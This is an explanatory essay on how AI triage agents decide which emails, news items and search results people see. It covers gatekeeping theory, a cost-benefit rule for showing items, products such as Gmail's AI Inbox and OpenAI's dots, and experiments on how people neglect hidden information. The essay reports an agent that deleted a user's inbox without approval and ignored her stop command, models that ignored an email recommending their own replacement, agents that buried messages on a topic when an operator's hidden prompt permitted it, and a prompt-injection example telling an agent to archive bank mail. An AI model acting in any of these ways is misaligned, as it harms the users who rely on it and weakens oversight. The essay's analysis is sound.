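# How AI agents that sort email, news and search decide what people see

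## What gatekeeping is and how an AI agent comes to do it

Gatekeeping means selecting which items reach an audience. The gatekeeper can be a person, an organisation or a program. Newspaper editors select wire stories, secretaries screen phone calls and spam filters screen email. More recently, AI agents have begun to do this too. An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a mail account. People now let agents read their inboxes, compile their news digests and run their searches, and the agents show them only a small part of what they find.

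A person usually cannot tell when the agent has left something out. If the agent archives a landlord's letter about next year's rent before the person sees it, the screen looks just as it would if the landlord had never written. Leaving out an item in this way is influence by omission, whereas a person has to read persuasive content before it can change what they believe or do.

The theory of gatekeeping began with a wartime study of what Americans ate. In 1943 the psychologist Kurt Lewin, in *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, reported interviews with 107 housewives in a midwestern town. He noted that families eat most of the food that reaches the table, so what people eat depends largely on how food gets there. It arrives through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning, and at each step along a channel a "gatekeeper" decides whether to let it through. In these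 households the wife controlled every channel except the garden. Some edible things never reached the point of decision. American housewives did not think of live grasshoppers as food, so they never considered whether to serve them. Children influenced the wife's choices mainly by refusing what she served, so she learned nothing from this about the food she had left in the shop.

### How a triage agent sorts

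A triage agent is an AI agent that sorts incoming or retrieved items for a user and decides which to show, delay, summarise or drop.

1. The agent collects the items: new mail, the day's headlines, the pages that a search returns. A source it never looks at is in the position of the grasshoppers.
2. It scores each item by how much the item is likely to matter to the user.
3. It draws a line. Either everything above a threshold passes, or there is a fixed number of places (ten stories in a digest, say) and the highest scores fill them.
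4. It summarises what passed, often in a line or two per item.
5. It files, archives or deletes the rest.

Google's Priority Inbox, which Gmail introduced in 2010, scored messages and divided them by importance without a language model. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by its engineers Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes how it worked. The program used several hundred features of each message, such as the share of the sender's mail that the recipient usually read and whether the recipient had started the thread, to estimate the probability that the user would act on the message, for instance by opening or answering it, within a set period. It used one model for everybody, corrected by a personal model for each user. A threshold for each user then split the mail into important and not important.

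Priority Inbox learned which messages were important from what users did, so nobody had to tell it. Its learning formula counted a message that the user had no opportunity to see as zero error, so the program learned nothing from it. Priority Inbox only ranked mail, so users could still come across its mistakes. An agent that learned the same way but deleted low-scoring messages would never learn from the important ones it deleted by mistake.

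A language model can sort messages without producing a score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a test with a very simple triage agent. The model reads emails one at a time, reasons about each and ends with the word READ or IGNORE. It is told that ignored emails will be deleted. Without a score, anyone reviewing a decision can inspect only the model's reasoning, if someone saved it.

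*Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert on a 2025 Oxford symposium, distinguishes a chatbot, which typically responds to a prompt, from an agent, which acts on a changing environment over many steps. For gatekeeping, the important difference is in what the user knows and can check. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rent rise knows the subject and gets a text to check or dispute. The user of a triage agent asked no question about the landlord's letter, has no text to dispute and may not know that the agent made a choice about it.

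Search is somewhere in between. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, points out that the old page of ranked results showed several sources together and left the user to compare them, whereas an AI system can search, filter and synthesize sources into one fluent answer. The user still knows the question but no longer sees the other results.

### When an item is worth showing

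Every filter trades one cost against another. Showing an item takes up the reader's time, and dropping it risks whatever follows from not knowing. An item is worth showing if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the item matters, L is the cost of missing it if it does, and c is the cost of reading it.

A fuller version of this rule is older than Gmail. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a Microsoft Research paper that dates from 1999 and went online under the later year, applied it to pop-up alerts about new email. Their program assigned each message a probability of belonging to each of several urgency classes, and each class had its own rate of loss per minute of delay:

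expected criticality = Σ (rate of loss in class i) × (probability that the message belongs to class i)

The expected loss from keeping quiet is this figure multiplied by the time until the user would have checked the mail anyway. The program was meant to sound an alert when the loss it could avert exceeded the expected loss from interrupting the user, which it estimated from the user's calendar, typing and office noise. In a small trial, one author rated 200 of the messages by hand, and the ratings correlated at 0.9 with the computed criticality. When the program kept quiet, the message stayed in the inbox for the user to find later. If an agent deletes a message, the user never sees it and bears the whole of L.

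If c is 1 minute and L is 200 minutes, the time it might take to repair a missed deadline, then the item is worth showing when p exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%. An email with a 2% chance of mattering should pass, because hiding it would lose an expected four minutes, but one with a 0.4% chance should not, because the expected loss is only 0.8 minutes.

Suppose the agent drops 100 emails, each with a 0.4% chance of mattering. On average 0.4 of them matter, and if the emails are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one does. Missed items are things the user would have wanted to see but the filter did not show. The rule still benefits the user on average, because it saves 100 minutes of reading for an expected loss of 80 minutes. An agent that drops 100 such emails every working day will miss about two that matter each week, even if it applies the rule correctly every time.

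A good summary lowers the threshold for showing an item. If a one-line description takes five seconds to read, c falls to a twelfth of a minute and the threshold to about 0.04%, so all 100 of those emails are worth a line each. Showing only a fixed number of items is harder to defend, because an item's chances then depend on what else came in that day. The landlord's letter could be dropped because it arrived on a busy Monday, even though its p, L and c were the same as on a quiet day.

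The rule fails badly when the agent has to use one threshold for everything. Suppose a user gets a notice that their house insurance is about to lapse, from a sender they have never written to. It looks like marketing, so the agent puts p at 0.1%. If the notice is genuine and the house then burns down, the loss might be 100,000 minutes, roughly a year of work. The expected loss from discarding the notice is therefore 100 minutes, while reading it takes one minute. The right threshold for this email is 0.001%, but a filter set at 0.5%, which is correct for typical losses, discards it.

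Training a filter the way Priority Inbox was trained does little to prevent this. The program predicted whether the user would act on a message, and its measure of error didn't account for how much harm a miss would do. Sorting messages into urgency classes helps somewhat, but it still assigns an unusual message the average harm of a miss in its class. Very harmful misses are also rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and a user may be happy with the filter for years before one happens.

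It is also hard to find out what L and c are for a particular person. Aberdeen and colleagues found that users disagreed about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, and that their behaviour did not reveal their preference, so users had to adjust the threshold by marking messages themselves. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, personal models and thresholds cut the error rate from 45% to 31%. At the tuned thresholds, misses were three to four times as common as false alarms. Aberdeen and colleagues add that many of those misses were messages that people opened but admitted were unimportant.

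The case for filtering is nonetheless strong. When Google launched the feature, Aberdeen (2010), in *Email overload?*, described inboxes at the company receiving hundreds and sometimes thousands of messages a day, which is more than anyone reads. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow as agents write more of what there is to read, possibly more than an individual can check.

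The measured time savings are modest. Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues with similar volumes of mail, and *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported a 15% saving for typical Gmail users. Both figures compare users of the feature with non-users, so part of the gap may come from other differences between people who chose to switch it on and those who didn't.

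An unfiltered inbox can also keep people from seeing important messages. Suppose 300 emails arrive, ten of them matter, and the user has time to read 60. Reading the newest 60 turns up two of the ten on average, while a fairly poor filter might put eight of them in the top 60. Showing the newest emails first is also a form of gatekeeping, and it ignores how much each message matters. With an unfiltered inbox, though, the user at least knows that 240 messages remain unread and can go back to them.

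### What can bend a filter

The filter described so far works for the user, though its estimates are imperfect. Its choices can differ from the user's for four reasons: mistakes, the operator's interests, interference by an outsider, and an aim of the model's own. All four look the same to the user, who doesn't see the item.

Unintentional error is probably the most common cause. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks, most of them involving an invented mailbox of 65 messages. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its calls to the mail software ran without a fault. A call can run correctly and still fetch the wrong messages, apply an incomplete filter or do only part of the sorting, and these errors trigger no alarm. Each configuration had a single run, and some tasks needed functions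 that the test setup did not offer, but excluding the 54 doubtful tasks lowered Sonnet's score to 28.3%. Newer models will presumably do better.

The operator, the company that builds or runs the agent, may prefer that some of the user's messages go unread. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested how little prompting it takes to make an agent bury such messages. Six models each sorted inboxes of 20 messages for a product manager. A hidden instruction mentioned that a topic, such as billing complaints, had been attracting attention and that messages about it counted against the agent's performance. The researchers measured how much more often a model buried messages on that topic than other messages worth showing.

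When a few sentences of instructions, hidden from the user, expressly permitted manipulation, the difference was 0.72 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Llama still showed a difference of 0.198 when told never to let the topic affect how it handled emails. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that operators do not typically give such open permission, and they used only six inboxes, all written by hand.

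An operator can also change what gets through by revising a general policy, with no particular message in mind. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and logged the refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse Israel-related text much more often, with no announcement from OpenAI. People can see when a model refuses their request, but they might not see the same change inside a triage agent.

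Outsiders can influence how the agent sorts because it reads what they send. In a prompt injection, someone places text in an email or web page that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a fraudster could use an email to tell the agent to archive anything from the user's bank. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), which considers email assistants among other agents, argues that this weakness may be permanent.

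The last possibility is that the model's own training has left it with an aim that conflicts with the user's. This is what the READ-or-IGNORE assistant was for. After two ordinary emails it received a third, in which a colleague recommended a better AI assistant. In one version the colleague meant a replacement for the user's Slack assistant, and in the other a replacement for the email assistant itself. If a model ignores the second version more often than the first, the user's interests are a poor explanation, because only the threat to the model's own position has changed. (This is a paired test: an audit that gives a filter two items differing in one feature and compares what happens to them.)

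The email test was one of eight in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried did so at least some of the time in most of the eight. This does not show that the models want anything. The researchers tried direct instructions as a remedy, and in the email test they told the assistant to consider only the user's interests and needs, not its own. Across the eight tests, such instructions lowered the rate of misbehaviour for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but did not reduce it to zero. The instructions also named the exact misbehaviour, which an operator in ordinary use would have to guess in advance.

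## What Gmail's AI Inbox and always-on assistants show and leave out

At least five products from large AI companies can now sort a person's email with a language model: Google's AI Inbox and Tasks, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet and Meta's Muse. AI Inbox is a view inside Gmail, while the rest are general assistants that can also read email.

### Gmail's AI Inbox

Google announced AI Inbox in January 2026 as part of a set of AI features for Gmail's 3 billion users. Google's announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, compares it to a personalised briefing that filters out clutter. According to ContentGrip's *Google adds AI Inbox and Overviews to Gmail*, it shows suggested to-dos drawn from high-priority emails, such as bill reminders, and topics to catch up on, under headings such as "Purchases" and "Finances".

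Gmail prioritises email by working out which people are most important to the user. Google names three signals: whom the user emails frequently, who is in the contacts list, and what relationships Gmail can infer from the content of messages. The first two favour people the user already knows. A hospital booking office or a new landlord's agent gets no boost from either, and a no-reply address probably never will, because nobody writes back to it.

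Yet Google's examples of high-stakes items that should rise to the top, a bill due tomorrow and a dentist's reminder, often come from senders of this kind. Gmail must therefore also weigh what a message is about. Google does not explain how, or what happens when an important-looking message comes from a sender with no history, like the one about the lapsing house insurance in the previous section.

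A to-do list also favours messages that ask for something. Suppose a friend writes that her father has died. The email has no task or deadline, and it belongs under neither "Purchases" nor "Finances". It may still appear if she writes often, but the same news from an old friend who hasn't written for ten years would be less likely to.

Summaries can leave things out even when the message passes the filter. Suppose a bank emails a monthly statement and mentions in the fourth paragraph that overdraft fees will double. A line under "Finances" that mentions only a new statement is accurate but omits the important news about fees. The user has little reason to open the email, since the summary seems to cover it.

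Gmail's AI Overviews, which Google launched at the same time as AI Inbox, condense long threads and answer questions that users type into search about their mail. Google's example is a question about which plumber quoted for a bathroom renovation the year before. Such an answer can leave out relevant emails. If two plumbers sent quotes and the answer names only one, the user may well have forgotten the other.

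Blake Barnes, who heads product management for Gmail, said in an interview that the overviews give exact citations, so users can check an answer against the original emails (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*). This helps with invented or distorted answers, but not with the second plumber, whose email has no citation because Gmail did not use it. Gmail Live, a voice search that answers questions about the user's mail and shows cards for its sources, has the same limitation. Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* gives 15 October 2026 as the start of its rollout to paying business customers.

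Google gave AI Inbox to trusted testers first and promised wider access within months. In February, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) introduced inbox questions and personalised drafting for companies testing Google's early releases, but did not include AI Inbox. In March, Barnes told Fortune that clearing the clutter was the hardest of the problems Gmail was working on.

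Barnes also described how Gmail will come to act more independently. Gmail now suggests replies, and the user decides whether to send them. Later it will propose actions for approval, and eventually users will be able to let it send certain kinds of email on its own. These stages cover sending email and taking other actions, but not choosing which emails to highlight, which AI Inbox already does for the user. Someone who would never let Gmail send a reply they hadn't read may still let it decide which 10 of 100 emails they read.

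Google does not say where AI Inbox leaves the mail it doesn't highlight. ContentGrip calls the feature a view, which suggests that everything stays in the ordinary inbox. If so, users who still check the ordinary inbox can come across missed items there, as they could with Priority Inbox. In Gmail generally, archived messages leave the inbox but remain searchable, though search only helps users who suspect the message exists. Deleted messages stay in the bin for 30 days.

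### OpenAI's dots

A dot is an agent in ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. It launched on 29 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs, such as a mail account, and sets what it can do without asking. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot also draws on ChatGPT's memory of the user and learns how the user likes to work.

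OpenAI first offered dots only on its more expensive plans. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was because dots need a lot of computing power and because a small rollout would show how people use them. Business and university customers on Enterprise and Edu plans got dots from 18 November unless an administrator opted out.

On 2 December OpenAI extended dots, its always-on AI agents, to ChatGPT Plus, its cheaper personal plan, worldwide and at no extra cost. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also announced access in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, notes that the Pro plan, previously the usual way to get a dot on a personal account, starts at $100.

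OpenAI's examples of household use mostly involve monitoring. A dot can detect an unexpected rise in an internet bill or a $300 price drop on a recently bought television, or search websites for apartments that fit a budget. Since 28 October, dots have also texted some American users when something relevant comes up.

When a dot watches for a rare event, silence is hard to interpret. If the user hears nothing about the internet bill, the price may not have changed, or the dot may have overlooked the bill, misread it or lost its connection to the mail account. OpenAI also applies usage limits to dots on its Standard business seats, and a dot that reached its limit might stop watching. A daily digest is slightly better because the user would notice if it failed to arrive. A short regular report that the dot had checked the bill and found no change would have the same advantage, but would give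 the user one more message to read.

A user looking for a flat does get results, but can't tell how complete they are. A dot that finds thirty suitable flats and shows six has left out 24 without the user knowing. If it judged the budget correctly but wrongly assumed that the user wouldn't live on a ground floor, all six would still look like good suggestions.

ChatGPT also has a simpler tool for watching mail. Eligible users can create a task that runs whenever a new message reaches a connected Gmail account, with conditions on the sender or subject. A task that requires "invoice" in the subject line won't run for an email headed "Your bill is ready". The rule is crude, but the user wrote it and can work out what it will miss. A dot told to look out for bills would probably catch both kinds of email and make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes would be much harder to predict.

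OpenAI gives users several controls over dots, including the ability to pause one at any time. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also lists access permissions and the review and approval of actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for what a dot may do, and a separate check before it acts. The settings in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* determine when ChatGPT can read a connected account and when it can act in it.

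These are sensible protections against an agent that might spend money or write to the wrong person, but they do much less to prevent omissions. When a dot doesn't mention an email, it takes no action that the user could approve or a check could stop. A user can tell a dot to report every message from the landlord, but this requires knowing beforehand which senders will matter.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT Pulse as a digest that can read Gmail and Google Calendar in the background if users opt in. Users can rate each topic in the digest and review their past ratings, but they cannot rate a topic that Pulse left out.

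Keverenge reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy a dot into a conversation. If other people then write to the dot directly, some of those messages may not reach the user's inbox, and the user could not find them there if the dot didn't mention them.

### Muse, Duet and Tasks

Meta had released Muse by early October 2026, when the security podcaster Parker (2026) discussed it and dots in *Hold Off on Muse*. Parker noted that both apps use friendly cartoon-like characters that may calm people's fears about AI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler has used Muse, dots and Duet side by side for email and has tried Google's Tasks, called Gemini Spark until November. Siegler (2026) compares them in *Blame My AI Agent*.

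Every morning Muse, dots and Duet each give Siegler a summary of the main overnight news and the key items in his inbox. In Muse he also built a Space, a page that the agent keeps up to date. The page has a checklist of emails he needs to answer, with deadlines and links. It also lists replies he is waiting for, which he had not explicitly asked it to track.

Duet and dots can produce similar pages. Siegler now finds Duet the most useful of the three, and suggests this may be because Anthropic's models are more advanced. He finds Tasks weaker than its rivals, even though Google runs both Tasks and Gmail.

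The table compares the products on the questions most relevant to what they leave out. The answers for AI Inbox come from Google's announcement; those for dots, from OpenAI's release notes up to the end of October and the help and product pages above; and those for the other three, from Siegler. "No answer" means the announcement, the release notes or Siegler's account leaves the question open.

| Question | AI Inbox | Dots | Muse, Duet and Tasks |
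|---|---|---|---|
| What does it read? | Gmail messages and the contacts list | The apps the user connects, plus ChatGPT's memory | The inbox and news (Muse and Duet); no answer for Tasks |
| What does it rank by? | Frequent correspondents, contacts and inferred relationships; also urgency, by a method Google does not explain | What it has learned about the user; no list of signals | In Siegler's Muse page, whether an email needs a reply and by when; otherwise no answer |
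| Where do unshown items go? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Does it delete anything? | No answer | No answer, though the user sets what it can do alone | No answer |
| Can the user see why it passed over an item? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Can the user change the rules? | No answer | Yes, through instructions and Custom Rules | Yes in Muse and Duet, by describing the page they want; no answer for Tasks |
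| Can the user review what it passed over? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Some of these products may well have controls that the table doesn't show. But in its announcement of AI Inbox, Google says that the feature brings important mail to the top without explaining how users can find its mistakes. Priority Inbox let users correct it by marking messages, but Google mentions no equivalent for AI Inbox.

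### A user who stopped checking

Siegler used to empty his inbox every day, mostly by snoozing messages so they would come back later. He thinks he spent more time managing email than answering it. At first he did not trust agents to pick out what mattered, so he kept checking the inbox himself. After a few months he was comfortable leaving it to them because, he says, they were good at filtering out noise and spam and recognising what is important.

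This is one enthusiast's experience, and Siegler does not count the messages the agents caught or missed, but it is informative about how trust develops. He could see that the summaries were useful, and while he was also reading the inbox, he could see what the agents had left out. Once he stopped, his evidence of their quality came mainly from the items they showed him. People who supervise other automated systems often stop checking in the same way.

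Siegler always rejects the replies his agents draft, because he wants to know what is going out in his name and what he might be agreeing to. He finds reviewing the drafts tedious. So he trusts the agents less with drafts, which he could read and reject, than with decisions he mostly can't see, such as which emails to pass over. This is understandable, because a bad reply would embarrass him in front of someone he knows, while a passed-over email causes no visible trouble at the time.

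The fair baseline for the agents is how Siegler handled email before he used them. Someone who postpones most of his email every day already misses things, and Siegler reports that the agents often alert him to messages he might have overlooked. An agent that hides a few important messages could still leave him better informed than he was before. Running three agents at once also gives him some protection, since one may catch what another misses, though few people will pay for three.

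An agent's filtering also hurts people other than its user. Siegler jokes that anyone still waiting for a reply should blame his agent, and he expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse. The rule in the previous section covered only the user's losses, not the sender's. A student who writes to a busy professor for advice may lose a great deal if an agent drops the email, while the professor loses almost nothing. An agent that served the professor perfectly would drop it, and the student couldn't tell whether that had happened or the professor wasn't interested.

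### The OpenClaw deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a Meta researcher who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat. Yue said on X that she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and to do nothing until she approved. She said it began deleting her mail in bulk and continued after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer to stop it there.

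Yue blamed the size of her inbox. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the agent program replaces the older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Yue concluded that her earlier instruction to wait for approval got lost in the summary. The agent then went on clearing the inbox without waiting for her approval.

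Only the model itself could enforce her rule, because the rule was just a sentence in the conversation. The stop command had the same weakness, since it was another message to an agent that was already deleting email. If the agent had had read-only access to the mail account, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction. The kind of permissions OpenAI describes for connected apps also limit access, which makes them more dependable than an instruction in a chat.

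Yue had first tested the agent on a small practice inbox, and its success there persuaded her to try it on the real one. The practice inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the test could not have revealed the problem.

She discovered the failure within minutes because deletions are easy to notice for someone who is watching. Losing an instruction in the same way could also make an agent leave something out without anyone noticing. Suppose a user tells an agent to summarise the inbox every morning and always include anything from the landlord. If compaction removes the second half of that instruction, the summaries keep arriving and look normal, and the user finds out about the missed email when the landlord asks why nobody answered.

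When Fortune asked Barnes in March about reports of agents deleting entire inboxes, he called them a cautionary tale and said that trust takes years to earn and can disappear very quickly. Deletions probably can destroy trust that quickly, but omissions may do much less damage because users learn of so few of them.

### How often the products miss something

No company appears to have published how often any of these products miss items. Barnes told Fortune that Google relies heavily on evaluation sets, which test the AI on a wide range of inputs to make sure its outputs stay grounded in facts. Such tests can show that a summary is true, but to measure misses, someone has to read the mail the agent left out and decide which messages the user would have wanted.

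An individual user can do this for a while, as Siegler did, but a short trial proves little. Suppose an agent hides one important message a month on average, and the misses are independent. The chance of a month with no misses is then e⁻¹, or about 37%. So more than a third of users who read everything for a month would find no mistakes and might reasonably stop checking. Over the following year, the agent would hide about twelve important messages from each of them.

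An agent that misses three important messages a month on average still has a 5% chance of missing none in a given month. Among a million users, that would be about 50,000 people whose own experience that month suggests their agent never misses anything. A longer trial gives better evidence, but the user has to keep reading the whole inbox, which is the work the agent was supposed to take over.

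## Experiments on what people infer from information they are not shown

A user who no longer checks the inbox has to infer what is in it from what the agent does and doesn't show. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a buyer has to judge a product when the seller says nothing about its quality. According to the theory of voluntary disclosure, the buyer should assume the worst, and sellers who expect this will disclose everything. But the theory requires conditions that triage agents don't meet, and in experiments many people fail to allow for missing information even when they could. Otherwise, leaving things out would hardly influence users, because they would assume the worst about anything the agent didn't show.

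### Why concealment should fail

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, but they can't see inside. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. The seller can still say nothing, or say something vague but true.

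Suppose buyers start by assuming that a silent seller's box is average and holds 50 apples.

1. Sellers with more than 50 apples get a better price by stating the number, so they state it.
2. The boxes of the remaining silent sellers hold 0 to 50 apples, or 25 on average. Buyers work this out and pay for 25.
3. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now lose money by staying silent, so they speak too.
4. The average for silent sellers falls to about 12, then 6, and so on, until the only sellers with nothing to gain from speaking are those with empty boxes.

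Economists call this unravelling. Buyers end up assuming that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Grossman reasons that a seller who says there are at least six apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven.

Grossman thought this fairly obvious in a market with many competing sellers. More surprisingly, it also holds for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. If so, a law against lying is enough to make sellers reveal the truth, and a law that also requires disclosure adds nothing.

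Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. The salesman can withhold data but can't misreport it, and the buyer can tell when something has been withheld. Whatever the data are, the salesman could always show all of them, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would:

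buyer's estimate after the report ≥ buyer's estimate after seeing everything

A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so the buyer's estimate can be too high in some cases only if it is too low in others. Since it is never too low, it is never too high either, and the buyer has learned everything relevant from the report.

### What the argument needs

Unravelling depends on at least five conditions:

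- The seller can't lie, or buyers can check the claim cheaply afterwards. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.
- Disclosure costs nothing, and buyers can take in everything the seller discloses.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers know what the seller wants them to believe.
- Buyers think the problem through, and sellers expect them to.

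The clearest failure of triage agents is that users don't know whether the agent has anything to tell them. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) deals with this problem in financial markets. When a company's managers say nothing, investors can't tell whether the managers have bad news or no news, so managers disclose only part of what they know.

In the apple example, suppose half of all sellers have never counted their apples and can't prove that they haven't. Out of 100 sellers, these 50 stay silent and have 50 apples each on average. Of the other 50, about 21 have fewer than 41 apples and also stay silent, with about 21 apples each on average. The 71 silent sellers together average about 41 apples per box, so a buyer who reasons correctly will pay for 41. A seller who has counted 30 apples gains by staying silent, while one who has counted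 45 does better by revealing the number. If 90% of sellers had counted, only those with fewer than about 24 apples could gain from silence.

An AI agent can hide a message much more easily than these sellers can hide information. A user's landlord, for example, doesn't write on almost any day of the year, so a user who sees no letter can reasonably assume that none came. That assumption lets the agent hide a letter on the day one does come.

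The argument could also apply to the companies' silence about how often their agents miss important items. If every company knew its own miss rate, the one with the lowest rate should publish it, then the one with the next lowest, and users could assume that any company still silent had a high rate. But users can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a high rate or has never measured its rate.

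Milgrom also considers a buyer with limited attention, who can take in only *k* of the available pieces of data. The salesman then shows the *k* most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Someone who reads the ten best of 200 reviews, and knows how the seller chose them, won't be fooled but will learn far less than from reading all 200. A ten-item digest has the same kind of limit by design. To allow for it, the reader needs to know how many items the agent chose from and what it was looking for.

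Grossman also has a remedy for qualities that are hard to describe or check, such as how well a factory built a car. The seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. This works because owners know when their cars break down. An operator could offer compensation for every important email its agent missed, but users can't claim for emails they never find out about.

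Unravelling often fails in ordinary markets too. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, includes why sellers don't voluntarily disclose among its three main theoretical questions.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game that meets its conditions far better than an inbox does. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to reveal it. Another player, the receiver, then guessed it. Senders earned more for high guesses, and receivers for accurate ones. Senders couldn't lie, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number. If unravelling worked perfectly, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

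Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent. For example, if senders hide every 1 and 2 and reveal every 3, 4 and 5, the right guess after silence is 1.5. A receiver who forgets that the sender chose to be silent would guess 3, the average of all five numbers.

Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. The receivers' guesses were consistent with their stated beliefs, so their error came from underestimating how bad the hidden numbers were, not from careless guessing. Senders predicted those guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended on their predictions. Senders with bad numbers therefore understood the receivers' mistake well enough to profit from it.

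The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be suspicious of missing information if they repeatedly find out what was withheld. Users of triage agents rarely find out what the agent did not show them.

### What you see is all there is

In the game with secret numbers, a receiver who gets no number notices that it is missing, but a user who reads a digest sees plenty of information and no sign that anything was left out. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied a situation closer to the digest, in which people see some of the evidence and have to take into account what they don't see.

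Participants at a University of Bonn laboratory had to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more of the numbers, chosen according to their guess. If they had guessed high, it showed all the remaining numbers above 100 and added lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three. If they had guessed low, it did the opposite.

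Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. Someone who had guessed high could therefore work out that every missing number was 50, 70 or 90, an average of 70.

A control group of 38 people saw the same numbers as the main group of 74, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. Both groups thus had the same information, but the control group had all of it on the screen. In one task, the visible numbers averaged 130 and two low numbers were hidden. The correct estimate was

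(4 × 130 + 2 × 70) / 6 = 110

The control group's average answer was 109.8. The main group's was 119.4, nearly halfway between the control group's answer and the 130 they would have got by averaging what they could see.

Enke measured the error on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely. Across eight tasks, the main group's error exceeded the control group's by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. The error cost the main group nearly 40% of their expected earnings from the estimates.

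The average error was about a half, but few people made half the necessary correction. Just over half of the participants used a consistent method, and 87% of those either got the answer exactly right or ignored the hidden numbers. (These figures also include two other groups who did nearly the same tasks.) Many people, then, don't think of the hidden numbers at all, rather than noticing the gap and correcting too little for it.

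Several further experiments support this explanation. When Enke added a hint telling people to pay attention to the numbers they weren't shown, the average error fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median error from 0.5 to 0.1. The hint gave no help with the calculation, but most people could already do it. Almost 80% gave the right answer when asked directly for the average of numbers that were all above or all below 100.

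In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, so what people saw was no longer slanted. Suppose four visible numbers average 130 and four are hidden. The best estimate for each hidden number is 100, so the best overall estimate is 115. Many participants still answered about 130. Even an AI agent that filters without bias can therefore leave people too confident in the few items they see.

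Participants ignored hidden numbers more when they were distracted by harder arithmetic. Some had to average awkward numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. The hidden numbers were all 70 in both cases, so they were equally easy to account for. But the participants with awkward numbers ignored the hidden ones more, by 0.2 to 0.3 on Enke's scale. Someone reading a morning digest before a meeting is presumably at least as distracted.

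Unlike Jin and colleagues, Enke found no sign that feedback helped. After each round of practice tasks, one group learned the true average and what their estimate would have earned, but they still made the same mistake afterwards. Perhaps this was because they learned that they were wrong but not that the hidden numbers were the reason. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke showed people the estimates of two other participants who had received the same information. Most kept their own answer even when the others disagreed.

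The error also appears when people learn from each other's results. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, used an investment game in which players could see how others' investments had turned out, and found strong evidence that players neglected selection. The problem was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, because sophisticated investors avoid bad projects, so their results make the available projects look better than they are.

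It is hard to say how large the error would be with a real triage agent. Enke's participants knew how many numbers were missing and exactly how the computer had chosen them. The user of an agent usually knows neither, so the error could well be larger. But Enke's tasks were abstract and paid at most €18, and someone whose job depends on a project may think harder about what the reports leave out.

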